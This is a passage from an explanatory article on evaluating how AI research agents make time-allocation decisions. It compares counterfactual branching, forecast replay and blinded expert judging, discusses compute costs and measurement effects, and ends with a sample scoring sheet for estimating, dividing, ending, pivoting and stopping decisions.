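Branching deals with luck through repetition. Some researchers also remove randomness from the continuations. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a system that samples different choices at the decision, then always takes the model's most likely next word. The comparison then depends on a single continuation per choice, which may not be typical. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at this setting, and model training adds more randomness.

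Each branch should be compared with other branches, never with the original attempt. Shah explains that rerunning an agent from an early step also gives it another chance at every later step. If a late mistake caused the failure, a rerun from a harmless early step will often avoid it and make the early step look responsible. He proposes blaming the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. This would help an evaluator tell whether a submission was late because of the stopping decision or because of a bad time estimate six hours earlier.

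The best choice also depends on how well the agent can carry it out. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between branches measures the effect of each choice given the agent's own later decisions. Suppose switching would gain 0.04 for a good programmer but nothing for an agent that can't get the new code to work. Branches run by that agent would show no benefit from switching. This is the right standard for judging the agent's decision, but it hides its lack of skill. The evaluator can have a stronger agent continue some of the branches to see whether the option itself was good.

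Forecasts raise the same issue in a simpler form, because the model is predicting its own performance. A weak agent that answers "impossible" may be right about what it can do. Expert judges are more likely to imagine themselves, rather than the agent, carrying out each option, so they need to see the agent's record on similar work.

### Cost and the effect of asking

Replay uses the least compute because nothing has to run again. It still takes tokens, since each question includes the log up to that point, and research logs are long. *BAGEN* limited SWE-bench to 512 forecasts per model and spread them across short and long attempts. Expert judges use no GPU time, but they need hours to read the logs.

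Evaluators can use fewer branches by starting with a few and adding more only when needed. *RESCUE* (2026), a robotics study, ran four branches from each saved point and increased this to 16 only where the result was close to the decision threshold. In the earlier example, four branches per option would use 40 GPU-hours and give a standard error of 0.028. Looking at the results partway calls for a stricter threshold, as it does with an agent's own scheduled checks. It also helps to confirm that a restored copy behaves like the original before running the rest.

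Li and colleagues used branches to train coding agents. They chose up to four decisions per attempt and ran only one alternative for each. Their method took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for ordinary training on the same number of main attempts. When both methods had equal time, theirs still did better, solving 41.7% of tasks against 36.7%. A single pair of continuations gives very little evidence about one decision, but training can average over thousands of pairs. An evaluator can also average over many pairs to learn whether an agent tends to persist too long, without judging any particular change of course.

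Asking an agent about a decision may also change how it behaves. In *BAGEN*, the questions can't affect the recorded attempt, but they include "impossible" as a possible answer, which the agent might never have considered while working. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that it would have stopped. In Akewar and Ranjan's study, the agent rated the importance of its own steps without being asked to estimate what recovery would require, and even these ratings did not match the measured value of saving. The correlation for first saves was −0.58, though with only ten tasks this could be due to chance.

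Forcing an option can change behaviour too, because an agent told to switch may put less effort into the new method than one that chose it. The evaluator can avoid this by running many copies from the same state, letting each decide freely, and grouping them by what they chose. This takes many runs if the agent rarely picks one of the options. The copies that switch may also be those that thought of a better idea, in which case the comparison reflects the quality of their ideas as well as the option they chose.

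Requiring a decision log may improve an agent's planning. Evaluators should run some attempts without a log and compare their final scores and share of time used with those of the logged attempts. If these differ, the graded decisions show only how the agent behaves when it has to explain its choices.

### A scoring sheet

The sheet below combines the three methods. The examples are invented and use figures from the eight-hour task where possible.

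| Decision | What the agent records | How to score it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating | a range for the length of each job and the time still needed | interval score, share of ranges containing the truth, and share that were too low | forecast 80–100 minutes, took 90: score 0.78 |
| Dividing | the planned time for pilots, full runs and reserve, and the best alternative plan | blinded judges, with branches for the largest choices | skipped six pilots, for an expected gain of 0.004 instead of 0.010: regret 0.006 |
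| Ending runs | the chance that the run will take the lead, and any sign of a fault | finish a random sample of ended runs, and add up the time spent on runs that could no longer win | finished ten ended runs, of which one would have taken the lead |
| Pivoting | the chance of success, likely gain and time needed for each direction | branches, or blinded judges if branches cost too much | persisted: regret 0.04, standard error 0.018 |
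| Stopping | the best next step, its expected gain and its cost | continue several copies from the submission and compare the average gain with the cost | copies gained 0.002 in a run costing 0.0045: right to stop |

The stopping example, like the one in the first section, depends on the price of GPU time, so the evaluator must set that price before the attempt and tell the agent.

An evaluator should also include decisions that left no obvious trace. An agent that keeps a weak run going makes a decision every time it checks the log, and scoring only the runs it ended would miss the mistake of letting that one continue. To catch pivots that an agent never considered, the evaluator should sample the points at which a full run finished, whatever the agent did next.

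The evaluator can't simply add up the regrets in different rows. The branches for an early decision include the agent's later mistakes, so the same weakness can appear in several rows. Each row should have its own average, with the number of decisions and the uncertainty. If the interval for a decision includes zero, the evaluator should record that decision as unresolved.
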